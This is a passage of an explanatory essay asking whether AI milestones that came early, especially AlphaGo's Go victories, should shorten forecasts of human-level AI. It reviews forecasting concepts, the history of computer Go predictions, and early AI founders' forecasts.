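# Whether AI milestones that arrived earlier than predicted, such as Go, should shorten AI timelines

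## The argument and the terms it uses

People have been predicting when advances in artificial intelligence (AI) will come for about as long as the field has existed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a 2018 count of around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, and traces surveys on the question back to 1972. Most of those predictions can't be checked yet, but many forecasts of smaller advances can, and in some well-known cases the advance came years before experts expected it. The question is whether those surprises are a reason to expect human-level AI sooner too.

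The usual example is Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid. It has far more possible sequences of moves than chess, and computers did not beat top players until nearly two decades after one beat the world chess champion. In January 2016 the company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna commented in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) that many experts had not expected AI to master the game within the next decade. That March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still describes the win as coming a decade before many experts thought possible.

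The argument is that experts' predictions for Go were about ten years too late, so their predictions for human-level AI are probably too late as well.

The inference works just as well with examples other than Go. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts for non-experts, says AI researchers' past estimates were too pessimistic and gives this as one reason to distrust their specific numbers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI with roughly the range of a human mind.) *The case for AGI by 2030* makes the same inference from simple computer programming, which AI managed earlier than predicted.

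A milestone is a stated achievement for AI that an observer can judge met or not met, such as "a program beats the best Go players in a match." "AI understands Go" doesn't qualify, because nobody could say on which day it became true. A timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over when human-level or more advanced AI will arrive. For example, someone might give it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2080, with the last 20% left for later or never.

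A common endpoint for AI timelines is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and her co-authors run. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* quotes the surveys' definition, which says HLMI arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is very demanding because it covers every task. Even if a program drafted contracts better and more cheaply than any lawyer, HLMI would not have arrived while human surgeons still outperformed machines.

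### Three claims in one

The common form of the argument combines three claims without distinguishing them: forecasters tend to predict slower progress than occurs, progress has sped up, and the methods behind the milestone are general, so fewer obstacles remain. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others, and each requires different evidence.

If forecasters tend to predict milestones too late, anyone who uses their dates should move them earlier. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests a reason they might. He argues that experts who say "decades" are mostly reporting how hard the problem feels with the tools they have, and that it keeps feeling that hard until very shortly before somebody solves it. His example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they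 flew. This argument supports wide uncertainty better than it supports a fixed correction, and Yudkowsky more or less says so, because people also called flight decades away when it really was.

Showing that experts lean toward predicting milestones too late requires many forecasts from the same kind of people, specifically their median forecasts. An individual's median is the date she thinks is as likely to be too late as too early. If her median for a laundry-folding robot is 2030, she gives even odds that it arrives by then. A group's median is the middle answer when all the members' answers are put in order. Alexander points out that forecasters who give 50% dates should therefore err early about as often as late. So even unbiased experts will see about half of their milestones arrive ahead of schedule, and only a share well above half would show a lean. A list of famous surprises cannot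 establish such a share, because the milestones became famous for being surprising (a selection effect), and because milestones that have not happened yet tend to be left out of the count, though nobody knows how late they will be (censoring).

Even if forecasts are shown to lean in one direction, it is unclear how to correct for it. Lead time is the number of years between a forecast and the predicted or actual event. Suppose an expert said in 2016 that some milestone would come in 2026, and it came in 2020. The predicted lead time was ten years and the actual one was four. If the same expert puts HLMI forty years away, the correction could subtract six years, leaving thirty-four, or shorten the lead time in proportion, leaving sixteen. One miss is consistent with both rules. Both also assume that an expert's bias about a particular task carries over to a judgement about all tasks at once,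 which is a strong assumption.

The claim that progress has sped up could be true even if no forecaster was biased. Testing it requires a measure that stays the same as the technology changes. The usual choice is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which AI systems are scored. One example is FrontierMath, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes as extremely challenging maths problems with answers that a computer can verify. If scores on such a test, or some other steady measure, rise faster after a certain year than before it, progress has sped up.

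A change of pace matters most to people who forecast by trend extrapolation, which means extending a measured rate of past progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a timeline this way. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, measured how fast the computation available to developers was growing (adjusted for better algorithms), and worked out when the supply would meet the need. As an invented example, if AGI needed a million times the computation of today's largest system, and the supply grew tenfold every two years, the gap would close in twelve years. If the supply grew tenfold every year, the wait would halve to six years, regardless of forecasters' psychology.

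Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says a change of this kind explains much of why his own forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a faster trend that had begun the year before would last, so he often forecast a pace midway between the old and the new. He also admits to an error that can make steady progress look like acceleration. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will be surprised by the next results, even though the underlying pace has not changed.

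Someone who has already revised their forecast to reflect a steeper trend should not move the date earlier again because past forecasts were too late, since that would count the same surprise twice.

The claim about methods does not depend on the milestone being early. Had AlphaGo won exactly when experts predicted, a general method would still have been good news for anyone trying to build a general system. Yudkowsky contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He thinks people mostly learned from Deep Blue that chess can be won with techniques that do not easily generalize, whereas AlphaGo looked like fairly general techniques applied to one game. He also gives a reason to be wary of early arrivals. People are unsure how much thinking a task requires, and the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose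 difficulty they most overestimated. People may therefore learn from an early arrival that the task was easier than they thought, but hardly anything about AI.

Seeing whether the same methods go on to do other things with little rebuilding would settle the question. Hassabis lists descendants of AlphaGo that learned chess from the rules alone and proved mathematical statements at the level of an olympiad medallist, and adds that DeepMind's general-purpose Gemini models borrow some of AlphaGo's techniques. This is real evidence that the approach works beyond Go, but it does not fully answer Brundage's objection. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which he wrote on the eve of the match with Lee Sedol, argues that the field was finding general approaches for building narrow systems, and that success at this need not bring much progress towards general ones. Hassabis himself calls DeepMind's scientific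 models highly specialized.

### The same argument in reverse

Some people use past forecasts to argue for the opposite conclusion. AI's founders expected far too much too soon, they say, so today's predicted dates are probably too early. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had encountered this view. He asked instead how people have predicted HLMI in the past, and whether anyone should adjust today's views to correct for the pattern. His question leaves open whether the correction would make timelines longer or shorter.

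It could be negative for two reasons. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, notes that people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to become experts in it, and that predictions of near events are more likely to be made public. Both would make published dates too early, though the project does not expect either effect to be enormous.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* explains how both arguments could be right about their own cases. People can see the full difficulty of some problems only after solving part of them. Until a self-driving car can stay in its lane, its makers cannot find out how much trouble windblown rubbish or a fire crew will cause. AI can then master particular tasks unexpectedly early, because they turn out not to need general intelligence, while the general goal looks further away as its remaining parts become clear. If so, a long run of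 milestones could arrive early and HLMI could still arrive late.

Neither the record on board games nor the founders' record is the better guide by default. A correction based on board games may not apply to HLMI, and one based on the founders' predictions may not apply to later experts, who know how those predictions turned out. Muehlhauser has the impression that many experts did learn from the early failures. If so, any tendency among later experts to predict milestones too late might partly be a reaction to the founders predicting them too early.

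### What makes an arrival early

Calling a milestone early requires a forecast with a date, a probability of reaching the milestone by then, and a test of success clear enough that two people would agree on when the machine passed it. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, forecasts a roughly 80% chance that by the end of the year AI will match a typical ten-year-old at Pokémon or a similarly hard video game, without any training aimed at that game. People could disagree about how well a typical ten-year-old plays, but the forecast could still be shown to be wrong.

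Much of the talk about when computers would master Go was not based on careful forecasting, and Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on the question. The prediction "a decade or more" gives a rough date but no probability, and that omission makes a large difference.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explains why with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that ends the game. Likewise, an expert who correctly gives a breakthrough a 5% chance each year will say "twenty years, on average" right up to the year it happens. The same 5% implies about a 10% chance that it happens within two years and a 40% chance within ten. If it happens in the second year, the expert will look foolish despite having made no mistake.

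When an event given a 10% chance happens, that therefore does not by itself show that the forecast was wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. If none ever did, the forecaster's probabilities would be too high. *Hurtling through 2026* contains five forecasts at about 80% and five harder ones at about 20%. If these are well calibrated, around four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should come true. Ten forecasts are too few to prove much about calibration either way, and a single forecast is far too few.

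The Brier score is the average, over a set of forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every question earns 0.25 without any knowledge. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. If one of five events forecast at 20% happens, the average is (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.16. A forecaster with a respectable record can therefore have a score of 0.64 on a single forecast, so that forecast alone is very little evidence about the forecaster.

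Long records of this sort identify superforecasters, people with a proven history of accurate short-range forecasts, usually on world events. An example would be someone who has beaten most rivals over several years of questions about elections and wars. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which discusses a large forecasting tournament, warns that there is limited evidence that superforecasters have an advantage in technical fields such as AI or in long-range forecasts.

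Alexander graded a list of AI milestones and found it hard, and partly subjective, to decide when AI had first achieved something. The wording of the test of success can move a milestone by years. One milestone on the list is a program that defeats the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, about 50,000. AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself before it faced Lee Sedol, so its victory did not meet that test.

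## What was predicted about computer Go, and what happened

Go's grading system makes it fairly easy to see how far a program is from the best human players. Amateur grades run from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, down to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. One grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. Professionals have separate dan grades, which are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* assumes that three professional grades equal one stone, and that the highest, professional 9 dan, equals 9 dan on the amateur scale. A program that needs four extra stones to play evenly against a top professional is therefore about four amateur grades weaker.

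### The forecasts of 1997

*To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (Johnson, 1997), published in the New York Times in July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, reported that an amateur with perhaps a year's experience could still beat the best Go programs. Chess programs searched ahead through the possible moves and scored the resulting positions, and Johnson explained why neither step worked for Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 200, so a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look seven moves ahead for each side. Scoring was even harder, because a program couldn't add up the pieces as it could in chess, and a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies.

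The article's famous forecast, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and fan of the game who did not write Go programs. Johnson also told readers that a computer victory over a Go champion would show that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. So people were treating Go as a test of general intelligence long before AlphaGo.

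Three weeks later, *Computers and games* (Finney, 1997), a post to a mailing list, reported a much better forecast. Players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, were giving about a 60% chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. Finney took this to mean that it was unlikely to happen soon. Unlike Hut's remark, this forecast had a date and a probability, so its implied median can be roughly estimated. If the chance was the same every year, it was about 4% a year, and the median falls in 2014. If the yearly chance started near zero and rose steadily, the median falls in early 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol between those two dates, in March 2016.

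Prize money was a third indication of opinion. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered 40 million Taiwanese dollars, over a million US dollars, for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap, and smaller sums for wins with a handicap of extra stones. People who doubted in 1997 that machines would master Go in the next few years were right. According to computer-go.info, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of eleven stones or more when the foundation ended its sponsorship after the 2001 tournament.

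In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a researcher of about that strength, thought the answers optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. They played a shortened match in the last days of December 2010. In *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), a poll of 36 members of a Go forum, 61% expected Tromp to win and 19% the computer. Tromp won 4–0 against a program called Many Faces of Go. A stronger program, Zen, had a rating that suggested it could beat him, but its author had decided not to enter. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) recounts that Tromp lost 3–1 to Zen about a year later, in January 2012.

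### Two calculations from hardware

From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs. In 2006 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts how often each first move led to a win, and spends most of its further effort on the moves that did best. This method needs no formula for scoring an unfinished position. More processors allow more simulated games, so extra hardware made programs stronger again.

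Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped build Deep Blue, predicted in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that brute force, the same exhaustive search that had won at chess, could produce a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years. He estimated that a single modern chip could run 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, that combining 480 such chips would multiply the speed by another 100, and that ten years of progress in chips would multiply it by 100 again. He thought the resulting machine, a million times as fast as Deep Blue, could search as deeply in Go as Deep Blue had in chess, provided that it skipped hopeless branches and reused its analysis of local fights. The leading Go programmers of the time belittled the idea.

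Hsu got the date right, since his ten years ended in 2017, but he was wrong about the method. Deep Blue had used search in place of judgement, and AlphaGo won because its designers found a way to build judgement back into the program. Hsu deserves some credit for expecting computing power to matter, though less than the date alone would suggest.

A year later, Bob Hearn used a similar approach and got a badly wrong forecast. In August 2008 the program MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, a professional 8 dan, with nine extra stones. One of its programmers mentioned that doubling the computation let MoGo win 63% of games against the original version. Hearn took this to be worth half a stone, so a whole stone needed four times the computing power, or about four years of hardware progress. Kim thought a game at eight stones would be hard for him, so Hearn multiplied eight stones by four years and got 32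 years, which put a program of Kim's strength in 2040. The answer surprised Hearn because ten years seemed intuitively reasonable to him, and that guess would have been nearly right.

He knew that his calculation was weak because it assumed nobody would improve the search method, and he guessed that improvements might shorten his forecast by a decade. People who replied on the same mailing list expected better algorithms to make a bigger difference. Even an honest extrapolation of a hardware trend can leave out most of the progress if it assumes a fixed algorithm.

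### The show of hands in June 2012

By 2012 programs were improving quickly. Zen's rank on KGS, a popular Go server, rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012. In March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a top professional, with five extra stones and then with four. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that Takemiya had no idea computer Go had come so far.

Some people who followed the game had already shortened their estimates. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the programs' progress and estimated that superhuman play was four years away. That June, a contributor to the Go forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* guessed "maybe 10 years". The following March, in Althofer's *Provocative Question*, a player asked about the remaining milestones said it was at least about five years away.

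Eminent computer scientists were more pessimistic at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) celebration of Alan Turing's centenary in June 2012, which some 33 Turing Award winners were due to attend. During a panel, somebody asked Ken Thompson, the inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, about the prospects for Go.

Thompson began by recalling a world computer chess championship in about 1980, where someone asked the participants whether and when a computer would beat the world champion. He said everyone except him had been far too optimistic. His own guess of 2011 was fourteen years too late, but the audience took the story as a warning against optimism.

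The moderator then asked for a show of hands on how many years Go would take, counting down in tens. Some people chose ninety, others fifty, and a fair number ten. When the moderator asked who thought it would take less than ten years, one man raised his hand while the others laughed. He said he based his estimate on the advances he saw, including the analysis of facial expressions. AlphaGo beat its first professional a little over three years later.

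The poll is weak evidence of what the audience believed. The moderator's "ten years" could mean "about ten years from now" or "within ten years". Someone who expected a machine champion in eight years could reasonably have raised a hand at ten and lowered it at "less than ten", thinking it meant almost at once. Many people never raised a hand. Those who did had just heard a famous colleague warn against optimism, had heard ninety years before any smaller number, and had to answer in front of their peers.

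The show of hands is also hard to interpret as a forecast because nobody told the audience whether to give the most likely decade or the date by which the odds were even. Suppose someone put the chance at a steady 3% each year. The most likely decade would be the first, at 26% against 19% for the second, but the median would be 23 years away. That person could vote for "under ten" as the most likely decade or "twenty" as the even-odds date. So it is a mistake to say, as some have, that the audience did worse than random guessers choosing among ten options.

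Even on a generous reading, the people polled were too pessimistic, since some raised their hands at fifty and ninety years, which is hard to explain away. But hardly any of them worked on Go, so the poll is better evidence of how distinguished people guess outside their specialty than of what was foreseeable. Anyone could have looked up Takemiya's defeat three months earlier.

### Ten years in 2014, five in 2015

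Rémi Coulom's prediction is harder to dismiss because he had invented Monte Carlo tree search for Go and written Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest programs. In May 2014 he told Wired that a machine might win without a handicap in maybe ten years, and added that he did not like making predictions.

His guess was reasonable given the evidence he had. Crazy Stone had beaten a professional with four extra stones in 2013, no better than Zen's result the year before, and four stones was still the usual handicap in 2014. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, written that summer by three researchers who had built a rival program, also says that progress had slowed in the past few years. Even so, one of the three, Jonathan Schaeffer, who ten years earlier had thought a computer would not beat Go's grand masters in his lifetime, now found it plausible that one soon would.

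Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, gives the same estimate based on a trend. Bostrom noted that programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. He does not show how he calculated this. Counting each professional grade as a full dan of progress would give about ten years, but three professional grades equal only one stone, so on that scale a program at 6 dan had about three years to go.

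By December 2014, two research groups had trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to predict the moves of strong human players. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network built by Chris Maddison and his co-authors beat an older program, GNU Go, in 97% of games and, without doing any search, matched a tree-search program that simulated a million positions per move. MIT Technology Review ran a headline that month saying that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. AlphaGo played its first match against a professional ten months later, and two of Maddison's co-authors, David Silver and Aja Huang, went on to lead the AlphaGo paper.

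Specialists disagreed. At a conference early in 2015, Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away. At about the same time, Ingo Althöfer, a mathematician active in computer Go, advised a colleague against making neural networks a central topic of a research proposal, which he later called the worst failure of intuition in his mathematical life.

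### How AlphaGo won

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which dealt with the two difficulties that Johnson had described in 1997.

- The policy network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability of being a good one. The DeepMind team trained it first to imitate strong players' moves in games from the KGS server, and then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. With its help the search can ignore most of the 200 or so legal moves.
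- The value network looks at a position and estimates who will win. The team trained it on positions from about 30 million games that the program had played against itself. A textbook on reinforcement learning had judged in 2012 that such methods could hardly work well for Go, precisely because the value of a position was so hard to learn.

During a game, the search explores moves that the policy network rates highly. At each new position, it combines the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, called a rollout, and the combined figure guides which moves it explores next. Cook calculated from the paper's results that removing the policy network lowered the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by about 813 points, removing rollouts by 713, and removing the value network by 474. With a 474-point gap, the stronger side wins about 94% of games. A program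 with any two of the three parts was still stronger than Crazy Stone or Zen.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by five games to nil, though Fan won two of five informal games played with shorter time limits.

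The January 2016 announcement prompted new forecasts, now about the match against Lee six weeks later, and most of those on record were again too pessimistic about AlphaGo. Lee wrote in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024) that he had expected an easy victory. The Future of Life Institute reported that he first predicted a 5–0 win for himself, then 4–1 after learning how the program worked. Petr Baudis, who had written another Go program, backed Lee because he saw nothing in AlphaGo's design that would fix tree search's trouble with long, complicated fights. Cook relayed a report that Ke Jie, then a world champion, gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance at the strength it had shown so far.

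They were judging the October program from its published games, and DeepMind had five more months to improve it. Brundage instead extrapolated from the published relationship between hardware and playing strength to the longer thinking time of the coming match. He found that the extra time alone might bring AlphaGo to about Lee's level. Because DeepMind was also known to be improving the program, he gave it a very good chance of winning. AlphaGo won 4–1, and in May 2017 it also beat Ke Jie.

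### What the trend gave

In June 2012, someone who looked only at playing strength, and not at expert opinion, could have forecast that a Go program would match the best humans in about 2017. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for decades, and Zen was ranked 5 dan on the KGS server. On a scale that puts the best professionals at 9 dan, Zen had four stones to gain, or a little under five if its KGS rank overstated its strength.

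That figure is approximate. Rating systems disagree by a stone or two, which moves the date by a year or two either way, and the choice of starting point also matters. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, was playing at about 6 kyu, judging by games in which trainee professionals gave it eleven stones. Programs took fourteen and a half years to rise ten grades from there to 5 dan, or 0.7 grades a year. At that pace, gaining five more stones would take until 2019. Zen rose four grades in three years, and that faster pace gives early 2016. The trend therefore supported a range from 2016 to 2019, and even 2019 is earlier than the date Coulom predicted in 2014.

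Including the slowdown of 2012 to 2014 does not change the projected date much. Programs needed nine extra stones against a professional in August 2008 and four in the spring of 2014, an average improvement of 0.9 stones a year. At that rate, they would have closed the remaining four-stone gap in late 2018. Someone who looked only at those two slow years would have seen no progress and had no rate from which to project a date.

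Here are the main forecasts next to the outcome, counting the win over Lee in March 2016 as the event.

| Made | Forecaster | Basis | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | Judgement | 2097 or later | At least 81 years too late |
| 1997 | Foresight Exchange players | Betting odds | 60% before 2020 | Happened in time |
| After 1994 | David Levy | Judgement | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
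| 2007 | Hsu | Hardware calculation | By 2017 | Happened in time |
| 2008 | Hearn | Hardware trend | 2040 | 24 years too late |
| 2008 | Hearn | Judgement | 2018 | 2 years too late |
| 2011 | Yamashita | Trend in playing strength | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Trend in playing strength | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| 2014 | Coulom | Judgement | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| 2015 | Bowling | Judgement | 2020 at the latest | Happened in time |

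Extrapolating trends did not always work better than intuition. Hearn's intuitive prediction was 22 years closer than his extrapolation, and Bostrom had the right trend but apparently overestimated how far programs still had to improve. Yamashita's successful extrapolation used playing strength, which was what people wanted to predict, so it included everything that had been making programs stronger: better algorithms, faster machines and more programmers. Hearn's extrapolation used only one of those causes.

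The table also shows how much the size of the Go surprise depends on the forecaster. Coulom expected to wait ten years and waited less than two, so his forecast was more than five times the actual wait. Someone using the one-stone trend in 2012 would have expected to wait five years and waited not quite four. Yamashita expected to wait four years and waited five. Correcting other AI forecasts by Coulom's error would shorten them drastically. Using the error from the one-stone trend would shorten them mildly, and using Yamashita's would lengthen them.

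### Was the surprise real?

Brundage thought people were making too much of the surprise, partly because the pessimistic quotations were selected. DeepMind contributed a good deal to the belief that a win was at least ten years off by stating it in the scientific paper and again in the public announcement, Google Research's *AlphaGo*. Neither was a survey, and a company has no reason to play down how unexpected its achievement is. As counterexamples, Brundage could cite Bowling, Yamashita and himself, since he had said publicly before the announcement that Coulom's pessimism was unjustified.

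The table is consistent with this. Half of its forecasts were met or came within two years of the event, and the other half were at least eight years too late. The table is not a fair sample of opinion either, but it shows that not everyone who thought about Go expected a long wait.

Well-informed people were still surprised, and Brundage accepts this. Coulom knew as much about Go programs as anyone. David Levy had worked on computer games nearly all his adult life and had correctly predicted 1997 for chess, but he had been predicting 2035 for Go. He explained in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that strong Go players often cannot say why one move is better than another, so he did not see how programmers could extract the knowledge a champion program would need. AlphaGo learned from examples, so nobody had to put that knowledge into words. Levy's mistake about the method put his date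 off by decades.

Huang (2016) announced the victory over Fan on the programmers' mailing list, in a message titled *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, and members replied with astonishment. Simon Lucas, a researcher in game AI, could not think of another mature and strongly contested AI challenge in which a new system had improved so much on the existing ones. David Fotland, who had been writing Go programs for decades, considered the advance equal to the invention of Monte Carlo tree search.

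But these two were mainly remarking on the size of the jump. Huang told the list that AlphaGo did well against Crazy Stone and Zen even when it gave them four extra stones. At one stone a year, that is four years of progress in a single step. Someone who correctly forecast 2017 back in 2012 could still have been astonished in January 2016 when the remaining gap closed all at once. So the specialists' amazement is good evidence that progress was uneven, but weaker evidence that their dates had been far off.

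### Hardware, people and the missing forecast of effort

Brundage also argued that much of the jump came from greater resources. A common comparison of AlphaGo with its rivals used a version running on 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and eight graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks fast. He noted that with a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the latest experimental version of Zen. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program was reported to use. With the same algorithm, AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2,200 on the smallest configuration to well over 3,000 on the largest, roughly from amateur to professional level. Brundage thought AlphaGo would still be somewhat stronger than its rivals on equal hardware, but he could not tell by how much.

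He also noted that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two building a competing program. If a large team of experts with a huge cluster makes fast progress on a problem that small teams had worked on with modest machines, that progress is weaker evidence about the problem's difficulty than it first appears.

The hardware argument needs two adjustments. First, the equal-hardware comparison leaves out AlphaGo's ability to turn more hardware into more strength, which is an algorithmic advance. Baudis agreed that computing power was a big part of the success, but pointed out that anyone who had tried to run tree search on a cluster knew how hard it was to make the extra machines useful. Second, the comparison covers only the machines used during play, not those used to train the networks. Baudis listed 50 GPUs for about three weeks for the first policy network,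 50 GPU-weeks for the value network, and a smaller amount for the self-play stage. Together that is about 200 weeks, or nearly four years, of work for one GPU. Even on a single GPU, AlphaGo therefore relied on training that a hobbyist could not easily have afforded, which makes the comparison less equal but strengthens Brundage's general point about resources.

Brundage's third adjustment, for data, lost most of its justification within two years. He had noted that AlphaGo learned from many human games, and that learning without them would be more impressive. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) records that in October 2017 DeepMind revealed a version trained only by playing itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the program that had defeated Ke Jie.

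Judging by rival programs, DeepMind's extra effort brought the milestone forward by roughly two years. Those programs were also adopting neural networks, and in January 2016 the experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS. It was then about two stones behind the best professionals, and at the old pace it would have caught them around 2018. Brundage estimated that AlphaGo came perhaps a few years earlier than published results suggested it would. The other six or so years between Coulom's forecast and the event arose because he expected much slower progress than the long-run trend.

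Almost none of the forecasts accounted for the chance that a large company would take up the problem. Levy said afterwards that he had failed to allow for Hassabis deciding to work on Go. But about a year before the announcement, experts at a meeting had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone similar could speed up progress, according to the game-AI developer Alex Champandard. Silver and Huang were also known in the field. Silver had published an influential method for Go programs in 2007, and Huang had written a strong Go program.

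In 2014, the field of computer Go was small enough that one company could multiply the people and machines working on the problem many times over within about two years. A forecast for Go was therefore partly a forecast about whether anyone would fund a serious attempt. To expect a similar surprise for HLMI, a forecaster needs a reason to think that the effort behind it could still jump by a similar factor, and that existing timelines don't already account for the jump.

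## Predictions by named individuals, from 1957 to 2026

Chess, unlike Go, took longer than predicted. In a talk in 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he and his colleague Allen Newell published the prediction in 1958. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years after the talk. People in computer chess were still far too optimistic in about 1980, if Ken Thompson's story at the Turing centenary is right. Simon and Newell's forecast was a quarter of the actual wait for chess, while Coulom's was more than five times the actual wait for Go. Correcting today's HLMI forecasts by the chess error would make the predicted wait four times as long.

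### The founders of AI

Simon also expected general ability to arrive quickly, writing in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years, for a machine far cleverer than any person.

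For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) read or skimmed several histories of AI, then tracked down the original sources of many predictions to read them in context.

Some of these predictions look weaker in context. Just after his twenty-year prediction, Simon explained that people would keep the jobs where machines had the smallest productivity advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving people face to face. So he expected machines to be able to do any job by 1980, but people to remain the better choice for some of them, whereas HLMI requires machines to be better and cheaper at everything. His prediction was still wrong, since machines in 1980 couldn't do most human work.

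The most extreme quotation may be an invention. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied it in writing and later called the quotation made up. The article's other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", make his denial easier to believe. Minsky later recalled agreeing at the time with John McCarthy, another founder of AI, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so he may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was.

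Muehlhauser concluded that the optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some but not all of the early researchers thought HLMI, or something like it, might be only a couple of decades away. It is hard to say how many, because most early papers give no dates and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In the same article he argued that predictions are usually far too conservative, because people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. Shannon was right not to use that argument to shorten his own forecast for machines smarter than people.

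A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of how common the optimism was. They were asked when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The fifty years ended in 2022, so well over half of the answers were too early, but only about a quarter of the respondents shared anything like Simon's timetable.

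The popular story also includes a second round of failed promises in the 1980s. Muehlhauser thinks the 1980s boom was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. In the forecasts he examined, he found only three individual predictions of HLMI from 1971 to 1992, all based on extrapolating computer power. By the mid-1970s most researchers seem to have noticed how hard the general problem was.

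Muehlhauser has several reservations about his own review, which he calls incomplete and unsystematic. The collection contains 65 forecasts, of which about 70% come from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled it worked with an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, and they probably collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser also doubts his hindsight. He thinks he might well have believed Simon and Minsky after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, though he would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40 hours.

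That collection therefore contains five forecasts by the founders. They show that leading experts' predictions can be decades too early, but five statements from a few colleagues can't establish how AI experts generally forecast.

### Radiologists

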